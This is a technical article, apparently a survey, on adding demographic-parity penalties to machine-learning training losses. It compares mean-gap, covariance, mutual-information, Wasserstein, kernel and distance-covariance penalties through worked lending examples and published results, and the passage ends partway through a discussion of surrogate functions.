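# Demographic-parity penalties in training losses: how to build them, weigh them and see where they fail

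## What demographic parity requires and how a penalty enters training

Demographic parity is a fairness requirement for models that make or inform decisions about people. A model satisfies it when its output is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, the characteristic (such as sex or race) that defines the groups being compared. For yes/no decisions, this means the same share of every group must receive the positive decision. In the loan example from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), parity means that acceptance or denial has no correlation with group membership. Other names for demographic parity include statistical parity, independence and equal acceptance rate, according to the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020).

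One way to bring a model closer to demographic parity is to add a parity penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty grows as the model moves further from parity.

### Scores, decisions and two kinds of gap

Suppose a lender has 700 applicants from group A and 300 from group B, and approves 350 from group A and 90 from group B. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the positive decision, is 50% for group A and 30% for group B. The decision gap, the difference between those rates, is 20 percentage points. The lender could close the gap by approving 60 more people from group B, by approving 140 fewer from group A, or by approving 44% of each group, which keeps the total at 440. All three options satisfy demographic parity because it requires the selection rates to be equal but doesn't specify how high they should be.

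Most models do not produce the yes or no directly. As *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains, a model usually computes a score first, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the decision comes from comparing that score with a threshold. So there is another gap to look at. The score gap is the difference between the groups' average scores before any threshold applies. It is tempting to treat the score gap and the decision gap as two readings of one thing, but either can be zero while the other is large. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender could face either of these cases:

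| Case | Scores in group A | Scores in group B | Score gap | Decision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages | half at 0.70, half at 0.30 | 30% at 0.85, 70% at 0.35 | 0 | 20 points |
| Equal selection rates | half at 0.90, half at 0.40 | half at 0.60, half at 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |

Changing the threshold can also make equal selection rates unequal. If the lender in the bottom row raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, group A's selection rate stays at 50% and group B's falls to 0%. A stronger condition prevents this by requiring the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. *Classification* notes that any threshold then gives equal selection rates, provided the lender applies it to everyone. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) adopts this condition because groups can have quite different distributions of predictions even when the averages are identical.

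### Adding the penalty to the loss

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data is not enough to achieve demographic parity. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Calders and Verwer on census records in which about 30% of men and 11% of women had a high income, a gap of 0.19. A simple probabilistic classifier that used gender widened the gap to 0.34 in its predictions. Without the gender column, the gap was still 0.28 because other columns carried much of the same information. If the model is to treat the groups alike, it has to be trained to do so.

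Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an application into a score. The goal is to lower a loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the known outcomes. For yes/no outcomes the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is high when someone who repaid got a low score or someone who defaulted got a high one. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, usually from a small batch of records. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

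The general recipe for a parity penalty changes only the quantity that the program minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × parity penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how much parity counts relative to predictive error. At λ = 0, the penalty has no effect and training is ordinary. At a very large λ, the prediction loss hardly matters, and a model that gives everyone the same score does about as well on the total loss as any other.

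The decision gap cannot serve as the penalty because its gradient is zero. A tiny change to the parameters leaves almost every applicant on the same side of the threshold, so the selection rates do not move. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) gives this as one reason why selection rates are hard to optimise directly. Practitioners instead penalise a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the yes/no decision and is usually built from the scores. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), for instance, the penalty is the absolute difference between the groups' mean predicted probabilities in each batch, with no thresholding.

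To see what the extra term does in one training step, suppose the batch holds ten past applicants, seven from group A and three from group B. The penalty is the square of the score gap, and λ is 2.

1. The model scores all ten. The average is 0.55 in group A and 0.40 in group B; for simplicity, let every applicant sit at the group's average.
2. The program computes the prediction loss, here the average cross-entropy over the ten known outcomes.
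3. It computes the penalty: the score gap is 0.15, its square is 0.0225, and twice that adds 0.045 to the loss.
4. It differentiates the total. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so each applicant's score receives one contribution from the prediction loss and one from the penalty.
5. It converts these into changes to the parameters and applies them.

The fourth step, in numbers, looks like this. A negative sum means that the loss would fall if that applicant's score rose.

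| Applicant | From prediction loss | From penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | −0.18 | +0.09 | −0.10 |
| Group A, defaulted | +0.22 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Group B, repaid | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Group B, defaulted | +0.17 | −0.20 | −0.03 |

In the bottom row, with λ at 2, the step pushes towards a slightly higher score for a group B applicant who did not repay, because the gain in parity outweighs the loss in fit. The penalty also pushes harder on each group B score than on each group A score, because group B's average covers three people and group A's covers seven. All ten scores depend on the same parameters, so the model cannot adjust them separately, and the step instead changes the weights on features such as income or postcode. Kamishima and colleagues describe their penalty as steering the model away from features that depend on the sensitive attribute, so it worsens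 the fit least when other features predict the outcome well.

Two recent papers follow the same pattern. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) applies it to models that predict a quantity. Its algorithm uses one part of the data to estimate the model's average prediction at each value of the sensitive attribute. In one of its two modes, it then computes an accuracy gradient and a fairness gradient on another part and adds them. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) compares its own method with a baseline whose loss is cross-entropy plus λ times the squared gaps between groups' average raw scores.

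Surveys such as that of Pessach and Shmueli (2020) sort fairness methods by when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by relabelling or reweighting some records. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs, as the lender would do by setting a lower threshold for group B. A parity penalty is in-processing because it changes the training, and *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also classifies training with explicit fairness constraints as in-processing. According to *Classification*, intervening during training can preserve the most utility because the model is optimised with the criterion included, but it requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline, which a lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau does not have.

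### From the prejudice remover to the covariance constraint

In 2010, Calders and Verwer modified a simple classifier to shrink the decision gap. Kamishima and colleagues wanted a method that would work with any model that outputs probabilities, and after a workshop version in 2011 they published the prejudice remover. It adds a term to the loss of a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The term estimates the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its weight, η, corresponds to λ.

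On the census data, raising η to 30 cut the decision gap between men and women from 0.189 to 0.010, while accuracy fell from 0.851 to 0.769. Only about 24% of the people in those records had a high income, so a model that answered "low" for everybody would have had nearly the same accuracy, about 0.76, and no gap at all. Calders and Verwer's method did better on the same data, with a gap of almost exactly zero at an accuracy of 0.813. Kamishima and colleagues acknowledge that result, but argue that the older method would raise the credit scores of everyone in a disadvantaged group equally, whereas theirs can take account of each person's capacity to repay. They also report that their loss has many local minima (parameter settings that no small step improves but that are not the best available) and that results on synthetic data became unstable at large η.

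Zafar and colleagues (preprint 2015, conference paper 2017) removed that weakness for a family of simpler models. Their surrogate is the covariance between the sensitive attribute and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary. With two groups, this equals the gap in average distance times the product of the groups' shares (0.7 × 0.3 for the lender). The problem stays convex for these models, so it has no inferior local minima. They capped the covariance with a constraint and noted that an equivalent form moves the constraint into the loss as a penalty. The trained model does not need the sensitive attribute to make a decision, whereas the prejudice remover uses it in both training and prediction. The two methods had similar accuracy, with the covariance method slightly better on census data and slightly worse on a bank's marketing data.

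Equal selection rates don't imply a covariance near zero, even in a large sample, contrary to what Zafar and colleagues write in that paper. The lender with 50% approval in both groups and average scores 0.30 apart is a counterexample. They do acknowledge that they observed the link between covariance and selection rates only empirically, and that a precise mapping is hard to derive.

Both ideas are still in use. AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, includes the prejudice remover with a default weight of 1.0. Researchers also keep proposing new penalties, such as the *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025).

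### Whether parity is the right goal

The main objection to demographic parity is that even a perfect predictor violates it when the groups' base rates differ. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, which for the lender means the share who would repay. If the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, a perfect predictor approves exactly the 350 people in A and 90 in B who would repay, and violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw because, in their view, a predictor that matches the actual outcomes can hardly be called discriminatory.

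To reach parity from there, the lender has to make mistakes deliberately. It can approve 60 people in group B who will default, reject 140 in group A who would repay, or do some of each. Approving the 60 means fewer errors, but *Classification* assumes in a worked credit example that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. At that ratio, the 60 defaults cost 360 units, while the 140 lost customers cost 140. The cheapest way to reach parity would then be to reject good applicants in group A, which would leave nobody in group B better off.

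Hardt and colleagues propose an alternative, equalised odds, which requires groups to have equal error rates. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group must get a loan, and the same applies among people who would default. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. But when base rates differ, no score with any predictive value can satisfy both equalised odds and demographic parity, as *Classification* proves for yes/no outcomes.

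Demographic parity leaves open who is selected from each group. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe a decision maker who meets parity by deliberately picking unqualified members of a group, then uses their failures to justify discrimination. They add that parity for a whole group doesn't guarantee parity for its subsets. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) replies that the self-fulfilling failure comes from random, careless or malicious selection, and that optimising utility alongside parity removes much of the problem. This seems largely right for a parity penalty, because the total loss still includes the prediction loss, which careless choices raise.

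Even without intending to discriminate, a lender with 700 records from group A and 300 from group B may predict less accurately for group B, and equal selection rates would not reveal this. *Classification* applies an equal-acceptance rule to 174,047 American credit records from 2003 and finds a false positive rate for Black borrowers more than three times that for Asian borrowers. This test was limited to changing thresholds on an existing score, so a model trained for parity might do better.

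The case for parity starts from doubt about the labels. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends parity where flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome untrustworthy, and where a regulation or standard requires it. Kamishima and colleagues give the example of a bank that has refused minority applicants without assessing them. Its data contain too few of these applicants, and the gap is hard to detect from the data alone. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) take the argument furthest in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. They argue that if the difference in base rates comes entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection, the base rates would be equal in a world without those influences, and an accurate predictor would satisfy both parity and equalised odds. Part of the accuracy that a model appears to lose under parity would then be accuracy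 at reproducing the bias.

That argument holds only if "entirely" is true, and the data cannot show whether it is. *Classification* points out that the same difference in acceptance rates can come from a spiteful decision maker or from inequality elsewhere in society, and that no criterion computed from the observed records can distinguish the two. Zafar and colleagues think parity is attractive when the labels are past decisions that may have been biased, but possibly misleading when one can check whether those decisions were right. So the lender should first find out what its label column records. If it holds loan officers' past decisions, a "perfect" predictor only reproduces those decisions, and the base-rate objection loses most of its force. If it holds actual repayments, the objection is much stronger, although repayment records contain nothing about applicants the lender turned away.

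## Choosing a measure of the gap to penalise

Training closes only the gap that the penalty measures, so the lender has to choose which gap to measure. The options range from a difference between two averages to measures of any statistical dependence between the scores and the sensitive attribute. Broader measures miss fewer inequalities, but they take more computation, and they often reduce accuracy more because they rule out more models.

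Two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates. In a four-person example, both applicants in group A score 0.5, while those in group B score 0.1 and 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so the gap in average scores is 0. But with a threshold of 0.6, the lender approves nobody in group A and half of group B.

### Penalties built on averages

The simplest penalty uses the score gap:

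score gap = mean(A) − mean(B)

The penalty is the absolute value or the square of the gap between two groups' average scores. The derivative of the square is twice the gap, so it is a fifteenth as large at a gap of 0.01 as at 0.15. At a fixed λ, the prediction loss therefore usually keeps a small gap open. The absolute value has a gradient of the same size at every nonzero gap and can close the gap completely, but the gradient flips sign at zero, so training may oscillate around zero. With more than two groups, one can add up the squared differences between each group's average and the overall average, as Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) do in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. The computation takes one pass through the scores. The penalty depends only on average scores, so it does not detect other differences between the groups' scores,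 as in the four-person example.

As with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score is, for two groups, a gap in averages times a constant. To see why, code group A as 1 and group B as 0, and let p be group A's share of applicants. Then:

covariance = mean(attribute × score) − mean(attribute) × mean(score)

= p·mean(A) − p·[p·mean(A) + (1 − p)·mean(B)]

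= p(1 − p) × [mean(A) − mean(B)]

For the lender, p(1 − p) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a score gap of 0.15 gives a covariance of 0.0315. The constant affects the penalty's strength but not which models have zero covariance. If group B made up only 1% of applicants, the constant would be 0.0099 and the same score gap would give a covariance 21 times smaller. A penalty that squares the covariance would be 450 times smaller. A λ that works for one loan portfolio can therefore have almost no effect on another with a smaller minority.

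Unlike the score gap, covariance works when the attribute is a number, such as age, and there are no groups to average over. But it detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants aged 25, 45 and 65, with average scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7. The covariance between age and score is zero, although the 45-year-olds score 0.3 lower on average than the others.

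The prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues penalises mutual information:

mutual information = sum over decisions y and groups s of p(y, s) × log[p(y, s) / (p(y) × p(s))]

Here p(y, s) is the share of all applicants who belong to group s and receive decision y. If decisions and groups were independent, p(y, s) would equal p(y) × p(s), so every logarithm and the sum would be zero. To keep the term smooth, the prejudice remover uses the model's average predicted probabilities instead of actual shares. With average probabilities of 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B, the lender's mutual information is 0.0175 (using natural logarithms). Halving the gap while keeping the overall average at 0.44 reduces it to 0.0043, about a quarter of that, so near parity this penalty behaves much like a squared score gap.

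It also takes about as little computation and misses the same gaps, because it is zero whenever the average probabilities are equal. Mutual information between the attribute and the full range of scores would detect the gap in the four-person example, but it requires estimating whole distributions. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* notes that one approximation extends mutual information to regression, but only for attributes with separate categories.

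### How fairret packages a penalty

Most current models are trained in libraries such as PyTorch that use automatic differentiation. The library records each arithmetic step from parameters to loss, then works backwards through the record to compute the gradient. If a penalty is written as a smooth function of the scores, nobody has to derive its gradient by hand. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) used this to make fairness penalties interchangeable. Toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn generally need a model that they can retrain themselves, whereas fairret computes a single number that the user multiplies by λ and adds to the loss inside an existing training step. The extra computation doesn't grow with the complexity of the model, because the penalty and the original loss share the compute-heavy step of tracing scores back to parameters.

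The user passes in the scores and a table with one column per group, holding 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. For demographic parity, fairret computes each group's average score and compares it with the overall average:

violation of group k = |mean(k) / overall mean − 1|

Without dividing by the overall average score, a model could shrink the penalty by lowering everyone's scores. Halving every score halves the gap between the groups' average scores but leaves the ratio unchanged. With average scores of 0.50 and 0.30 and an overall average of 0.44, the lender's violations are 0.14 for group A and 0.32 for group B. The Norm penalty treats these violations as a vector and takes its length, which is 0.35. The SmoothMax penalty uses a smooth approximation of the largest violation.

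These versions tend to push all the scores in a group up or down by the same amount. The library also offers projection penalties. For these, an optimiser finds the scores closest to the model's own that have equal group averages and the same overall average. The penalty is the distance from the model's scores to these projected scores, and the library holds the projected scores fixed while it computes the gradient. Ten optimisation steps gave a reasonable approximation of the projection in the experiments of Buyl and colleagues. Projection penalties push individual scores by different amounts, lowering the high scores most in a group whose average is too high and raising the low scores most in a group whose average is too low.

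On four datasets, including bank marketing and credit card records, both penalties reduced parity violations with little loss of ranking accuracy, and the projection penalty did clearly better than SmoothMax. Both also beat the prejudice remover, a kernel-based penalty and an adversarial method, in which a second model is trained to predict the sensitive attribute. Part of that advantage arose because the test measured violations on several attributes, while the older methods could handle only one. But fairret also did better when Buyl and colleagues measured violations on that attribute alone. For demographic parity, though, every penalty in the library compares averages, so all would be zero in the four-person example.

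### Distances between whole score distributions

To catch that example, a penalty has to measure the distance between the two groups' entire score distributions. If that distance is zero, the distributions are the same. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) calls this condition strong demographic parity. Weak demographic parity requires only that the groups have equal average scores.

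The Wasserstein distance measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. With equally large groups, the program sorts the scores in each group, pairs them in order and averages the distances within pairs. In the four-person example, the pairs are 0.5 with 0.1 and 0.5 with 0.9. Both distances are 0.4, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4. Because of the sorting, this takes slightly more computation than an average, but still little.

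The same number has a second meaning that matters more to a lender. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, proved that for scores between 0 and 1, this distance equals the decision gap averaged over all possible thresholds:

Wasserstein distance = average over thresholds t of |share of A above t − share of B above t|

In the example, the lender approves everyone at thresholds below 0.1 and no one at thresholds above 0.9. Between 0.1 and 0.9, it approves half of group B, along with all of group A if the threshold is below 0.5 and none of group A if it is above. The decision gap is therefore 0.5 over 80% of the range, which averages to 0.4 again.

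Without the absolute value, the formula would give the score gap, which can be zero here because group A's advantage at low thresholds cancels group B's at high ones. The absolute value prevents this cancellation, so the Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the score gap. The two are equal when one group is ahead at every threshold, for instance when the distributions have the same shape and one sits higher. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) gives a related case in linear regression, where a squared version of the distance reduces to the square of a single average. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that the Wasserstein measure is equivalent to the decision gap if the model's outputs are already yes or no.

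Jiang and colleagues add to the loss each group's distance from a common target distribution. The target is the distribution that the groups can reach with the fewest expected changes to decisions, counting every person equally and treating every threshold as equally likely. With two groups of unequal size, that is the larger group's distribution. The lender would therefore move the scores of the 300 people in group B to match those of the 700 in group A. This changes fewer decisions, just as approving 60 more people in group B changes fewer than rejecting 140 in group A. During training, the gradient pulls each score towards the score it is matched with. In the four-person example, it would raise the 0.1 and lower the 0.9, while a score-gap penalty would do nothing.

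Kernel methods compare distributions through pairs of people instead. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two numbers, usually exp(−distance² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. Let a be the average similarity within group A, b the average within group B, and c the average between a member of A and a member of B. Two penalties then follow:

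maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), squared = a + b − 2c

Cauchy–Schwarz divergence = log a + log b − 2 log c

Both are zero when the distributions match, because people are then as similar across groups as within them. Both need every pair of scores in a batch, so doubling the batch quadruples the work. And both depend heavily on σ, as the four-person example shows:

| Kernel width σ | MMD, squared | Cauchy–Schwarz |
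|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.50 | 99.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |

With a width of 4, the kernel treats all four scores as nearly the same, so the penalty almost disappears. At 0.04, the MMD is large, but small changes to the scores hardly affect it, so its gradient is close to zero and can't guide training. The usual remedy is to set σ to the median distance between pairs of scores. *AdapFair* (2024) prefers the Wasserstein distance, arguing that an MMD may not reflect how far apart the distributions are.

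The *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* of December 2025 argues for the logarithmic version. Its theoretical argument is that when both distributions are Gaussian, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of how distributions differ. This is weaker support than it may appear, because the inequality only guarantees that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence brings a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence. Someone who trains with the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty would want a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence to guarantee a small Kullback–Leibler divergence.

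The table gives accuracy and the remaining gap between groups in the experiments, both in percent and averaged over ten runs. Adult and ACS-I contain census records on income, and COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants. HSIC is a dependence measure explained below, and the MMD penalty here compares the network's internal representations of people instead of their scores.

| Penalty | Adult, by gender | COMPAS, by race | ACS-I, by gender |
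|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 / 16.5 | 67.0 / 17.2 | 82.0 / 10.3 |
| Score gap | 82.4 / 1.3 | 65.0 / 8.7 | 81.3 / 1.0 |
| MMD | 81.9 / 2.5 | 64.4 / 4.4 | 80.9 / 2.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9 / 2.7 | 64.5 / 2.2 | 81.4 / 1.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8 / 0.7 | 67.2 / 5.6 | 80.0 / 0.4 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 / 2.4 | 65.6 / 1.8 | 81.9 / 0.8 |

Cauchy–Schwarz leaves the smallest gap on COMPAS, but on Adult and ACS-I the prejudice remover leaves a smaller one and loses more accuracy. On Adult, the plain score-gap penalty also leaves a smaller gap than Cauchy–Schwarz. Each row is one point on a trade-off curve, so the table doesn't show which penalty is best. When the researchers varied the weights, Cauchy–Schwarz had the smallest gap at most levels of accuracy. Its clearest advantage is on a criterion that none of these penalties targets directly, the difference in approval rates among people whose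 true label was positive. On Adult by gender, Cauchy–Schwarz cut that difference by 73%, while the score-gap penalty more than doubled it.

Matching whole distributions can have other drawbacks. Pfohl and colleagues trained clinical risk models on 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute. Penalising differences between groups' distributions of predictions made several measures of performance worse within nearly every group. Making the distributions equal also doesn't determine who in each group gets which score. Lazri, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness*, give an example with two women who score 0.50 and 0.25 and two men, Carl and Dan, who score 0.75 and 0.50. A loan officer who lowers Carl's score to 0.25 makes the two distributions identical, but Carl now ranks below Dan despite having the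 stronger application. In training, the prediction loss discourages such reversals, but the penalty does not.

### Dependence measures for continuous attributes

None of these distances applies directly to an attribute like age, because almost every applicant could have a different value. The lender can sort ages into bands, but the bands are arbitrary and hide differences within them. With a dependence measure, the lender can avoid bands and check whether applicants of similar age also tend to get similar scores.

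The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) does this with two kernels. For every pair of people i and j, the program computes the similarity of their scores, K(i, j), and of their attributes, L(i, j). It centres both tables so that each row and column averages zero, then takes the average product:

HSIC = (1/n²) × sum over all pairs of K(i, j) × L(i, j)

The kernels determine which kinds of dependence HSIC detects. If similarity is the product of two numbers, HSIC equals the squared covariance, summed over the attributes, so it misses the pattern in which applicants of 45 score lower than those of 25 and 65. If both the scores and the attribute use the bell-shaped kernel described above, HSIC is zero in the population only when the two are independent. This version needs a table with an entry for every pair of people. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*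 reports that a dataset of 66,666 records would need 4.4 billion entries, and its experiments use the product version for that reason. Training on batches makes the tables smaller but adds noise.

Distance covariance is computed the same way, but with distances instead of similarities. It is zero only when the two variables are independent, and it has no kernel width to choose, but it still requires a computation over all pairs of examples.

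Maximal correlation takes another route:

maximal correlation = largest possible correlation between f(score) and g(attribute), over all functions f and g

In the example with three ages, if everyone scores at their age group's average, the covariance between score and age is zero, but taking g as the distance from age 45 gives a perfect correlation, so the maximal correlation is 1. Like distance covariance, maximal correlation is zero only when the prediction and the attribute are independent. But no program can try every function, so the penalty has to approximate the maximal correlation, and a poor approximation will miss dependence. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* also notes that the established version of this penalty handles continuous predictions and attributes, but only one attribute at a time.

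### Several attributes at once

Treating attributes one at a time can fail badly. Suppose the lender has four equally large subgroups with these selection rates:

| | Race 1 | Race 2 | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose women and men get loans at the same rate, and so do two races, but women of race 1 are four times as likely to get a loan as women of race 2. Separate penalties for sex and for race would both be zero despite this gap. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that fairret has this weakness when users enter each attribute separately.

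The direct way to handle several protected attributes is to treat each combination as its own group. This works well for two sexes and two races, but two sexes, four ethnicities and three age bands already make 24 groups, some of them nearly empty.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* proposes a penalty that needs no such division. It joins all of a person's attributes into one list of numbers and computes the distance covariance between that list and the prediction. This catches the pattern in the table because people with equal scores are closer in their attributes, on average, than people with unequal scores. If each sex and each race is coded as 0 or 1, two people who differ in both attributes are √2 (about 1.41) apart, not 2. If each person's score equals their subgroup's selection rate, the average distance is then 0.71 between people with equal scores and 1 between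 people with unequal scores. The squared distance covariance is 0.044, whereas it is exactly zero when computed for sex and race separately.

The paper compares this penalty, CCdCov, with joint distance covariance (JdCov), an existing measure that also counts associations among the attributes. If older defendants are more often of one ethnicity, no change to the predictions can remove that association, so a JdCov penalty cannot reach zero and training may become unstable at large λ.

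The COMPAS test used gender, four ethnic categories and age as a continuous number. The researchers judged parity mainly by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the subgroups' distributions of predictions lie from the overall one. On test data, CCdCov cut it from 0.188 to 0.030, and JdCov reached a similar value. They also report the share of the variation in predictions that lies between subgroup averages, which is easier to interpret. This share was 25% without a penalty, 9% with CCdCov and 10% with JdCov. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2% with CCdCov and 64.6% with JdCov. Statistical tests still rejected independence for both models, which the researchers expected because they had chosen moderate weights. Some differences also remained among the youngest and oldest people, and the training data contained only 71 people over 65. On the validation data, raising λ above 40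 continued to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence under CCdCov but not under JdCov.

The other test predicted the number of claims on 100,000 motor insurance policies, with gender and ten regions as sensitive attributes. The model received neither attribute as an input. The share of variation between subgroups fell from 8.1% to 0.6% with either penalty. Prediction error, measured by Poisson deviance, rose by 0.8% with CCdCov and 1.6% with JdCov. Predictions worsened much less than on COMPAS, which is unsurprising, since the subgroups differed less to begin with and the dataset was far larger.

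### When independence is the wrong target

A lender or insurer may care only about averages: no group should pay more on average, but their distributions may differ. In July 2026, *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* argued that dependence penalties fit this aim poorly. Those that target full independence also constrain the spread and the extremes of the predictions, which can reduce accuracy with no benefit to the averages. Those that rely on covariance can miss differences in averages altogether. The paper penalises the quantity of interest directly:

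DPVar = variance, across values of the attribute, of the average prediction at each value

For two groups, this is p(1 − p) times the squared score gap, so the lender gains nothing new from it. It helps when attributes are continuous or numerous, because too few people share the same values to compute a group average directly. A second model then has to estimate those averages, and it has to be updated as the main model changes.

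In a simulation, the researchers built one feature whose average varied with the attribute along a curve, and another whose average stayed constant while its spread varied. A penalty on averages should reduce the model's reliance on the first feature but not the second. Their faster algorithm, FBO, followed the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range, while their other algorithm, ITD, moved in the same direction but covered less of the range. HSIC and a penalty based on linear correlation did not detect the curve. However, the test used HSIC with the product kernel, which misses curves by construction, so it does not show how a bell-shaped kernel would have done.

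Results on less artificial data were more mixed. On 21 regression datasets, ITD most often had the lowest error at each of three limits on DPVar, and FBO usually came second. The researchers chose the "sensitive" columns in these datasets because they predicted the target and were related to other columns, not because anyone regards them as sensitive. On crime records from 1,994 US communities, with a ten-number demographic profile as the attribute, HSIC matched the two new algorithms over most of the range. Its complete search took 0.58 seconds, compared with 9.4 for FBO and 46.6 for ITD. The argument about targets seems right to me in principle, but on the crime data HSIC, a much simpler penalty, performed nearly as well.

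 The aim of the penalty is a reason to choose DPVar, then, but a lender with similar data should try linear HSIC first.

### Matching the measure to the use

If the lender always approves applicants who score above 0.6, only the decision gap at 0.6 matters. Penalising the score gap is a simple first attempt, but a surrogate centred on 0.6 approximates that decision gap more closely. Matching the groups' whole score distributions would sacrifice accuracy to close gaps at thresholds the lender never uses.

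If the decision threshold will change, the Wasserstein distance is the natural choice because it is the average decision gap across thresholds. *findr* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) uses it for credit risk, where thresholds vary with the product, the portfolio and the state of the economy. The framework can target demographic parity, although the paper focuses on comparing people with the same repayment outcome. The standard distance counts all thresholds equally, including ones no lender would set. If the threshold only moves between 0.5 and 0.7, it is better to penalise the average gap over that range.

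When the lender ranks applicants and funds the best 100, only their order matters. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 keeps that order but changes the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, so the distance should compare percentile ranks instead of raw scores. It then equals the decision gap averaged over every possible number of loans. Ranks, like decisions, need a smooth approximation during training. If only applicants at the top of the list can receive loans, parity further down is unnecessary. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the groups' predictions to have equal distributions only above a chosen cut-off, with the same share of each group above it. Their method adjusts a finished model's predictions, but they describe a 2025 method that imposes a similar condition during training.

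For a regression that predicts a price or claim count, the choice depends on which differences matter. If the concern is that one group pays more on average, the score gap is enough for a few groups, and DPVar extends it to continuous attributes. If it also matters who receives the very high premiums, the Wasserstein distance suits separate groups and distance covariance suits continuous or combined attributes. An insurer also needs to check the total number of predicted claims, because a penalised model may predict too many or too few. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* recommends correcting that total after training.

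## Checking that a small penalty means equal decisions

Whichever gap the lender penalises, training uses a smooth approximation of the decisions. The gap in that approximation can reach zero while a gap remains in the actual decisions, so the lender has to compare the two.

### What replaces the yes or no

Let t be an applicant's signed distance from the threshold. The lender approves when t is above 0 and refuses otherwise. In logistic regression, t is usually the weighted sum of features, so t = 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The decision is a step function of t, 0 up to the threshold and 1 beyond it, which is why it has no useful gradient. A surrogate g(t) takes the place of the step:

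surrogate gap = mean of g(t) in group A − mean of g(t) in group B

Suppose each group has four applicants. In group A the distances are +1, +1, +1 and −3, and in group B they are −1, −1, −1 and +3. The lender approves three of the four in group A and one of the four in group B, a decision gap of 50 points. The common surrogates give very different answers:

| Function | g(t) | Mean in A | Mean in B | Gap |
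|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decision | 1 if t > 0, otherwise 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Linear | t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + t) | 1.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^t) | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−t) | 0.560 | 0.440 | 0.120 |
| Sharpened sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−5t) | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.490 |

With the linear surrogate, which is the covariance penalty up to a constant, the score of one applicant far below the threshold can cancel the scores of three just above it. The same happens here with the log-sigmoid because it is nearly linear above the threshold. The hinge gives the right result here only by chance. If the approved applicant in group B moved from +3 to +5, the hinge gap would fall to 0 even though no decision would change.

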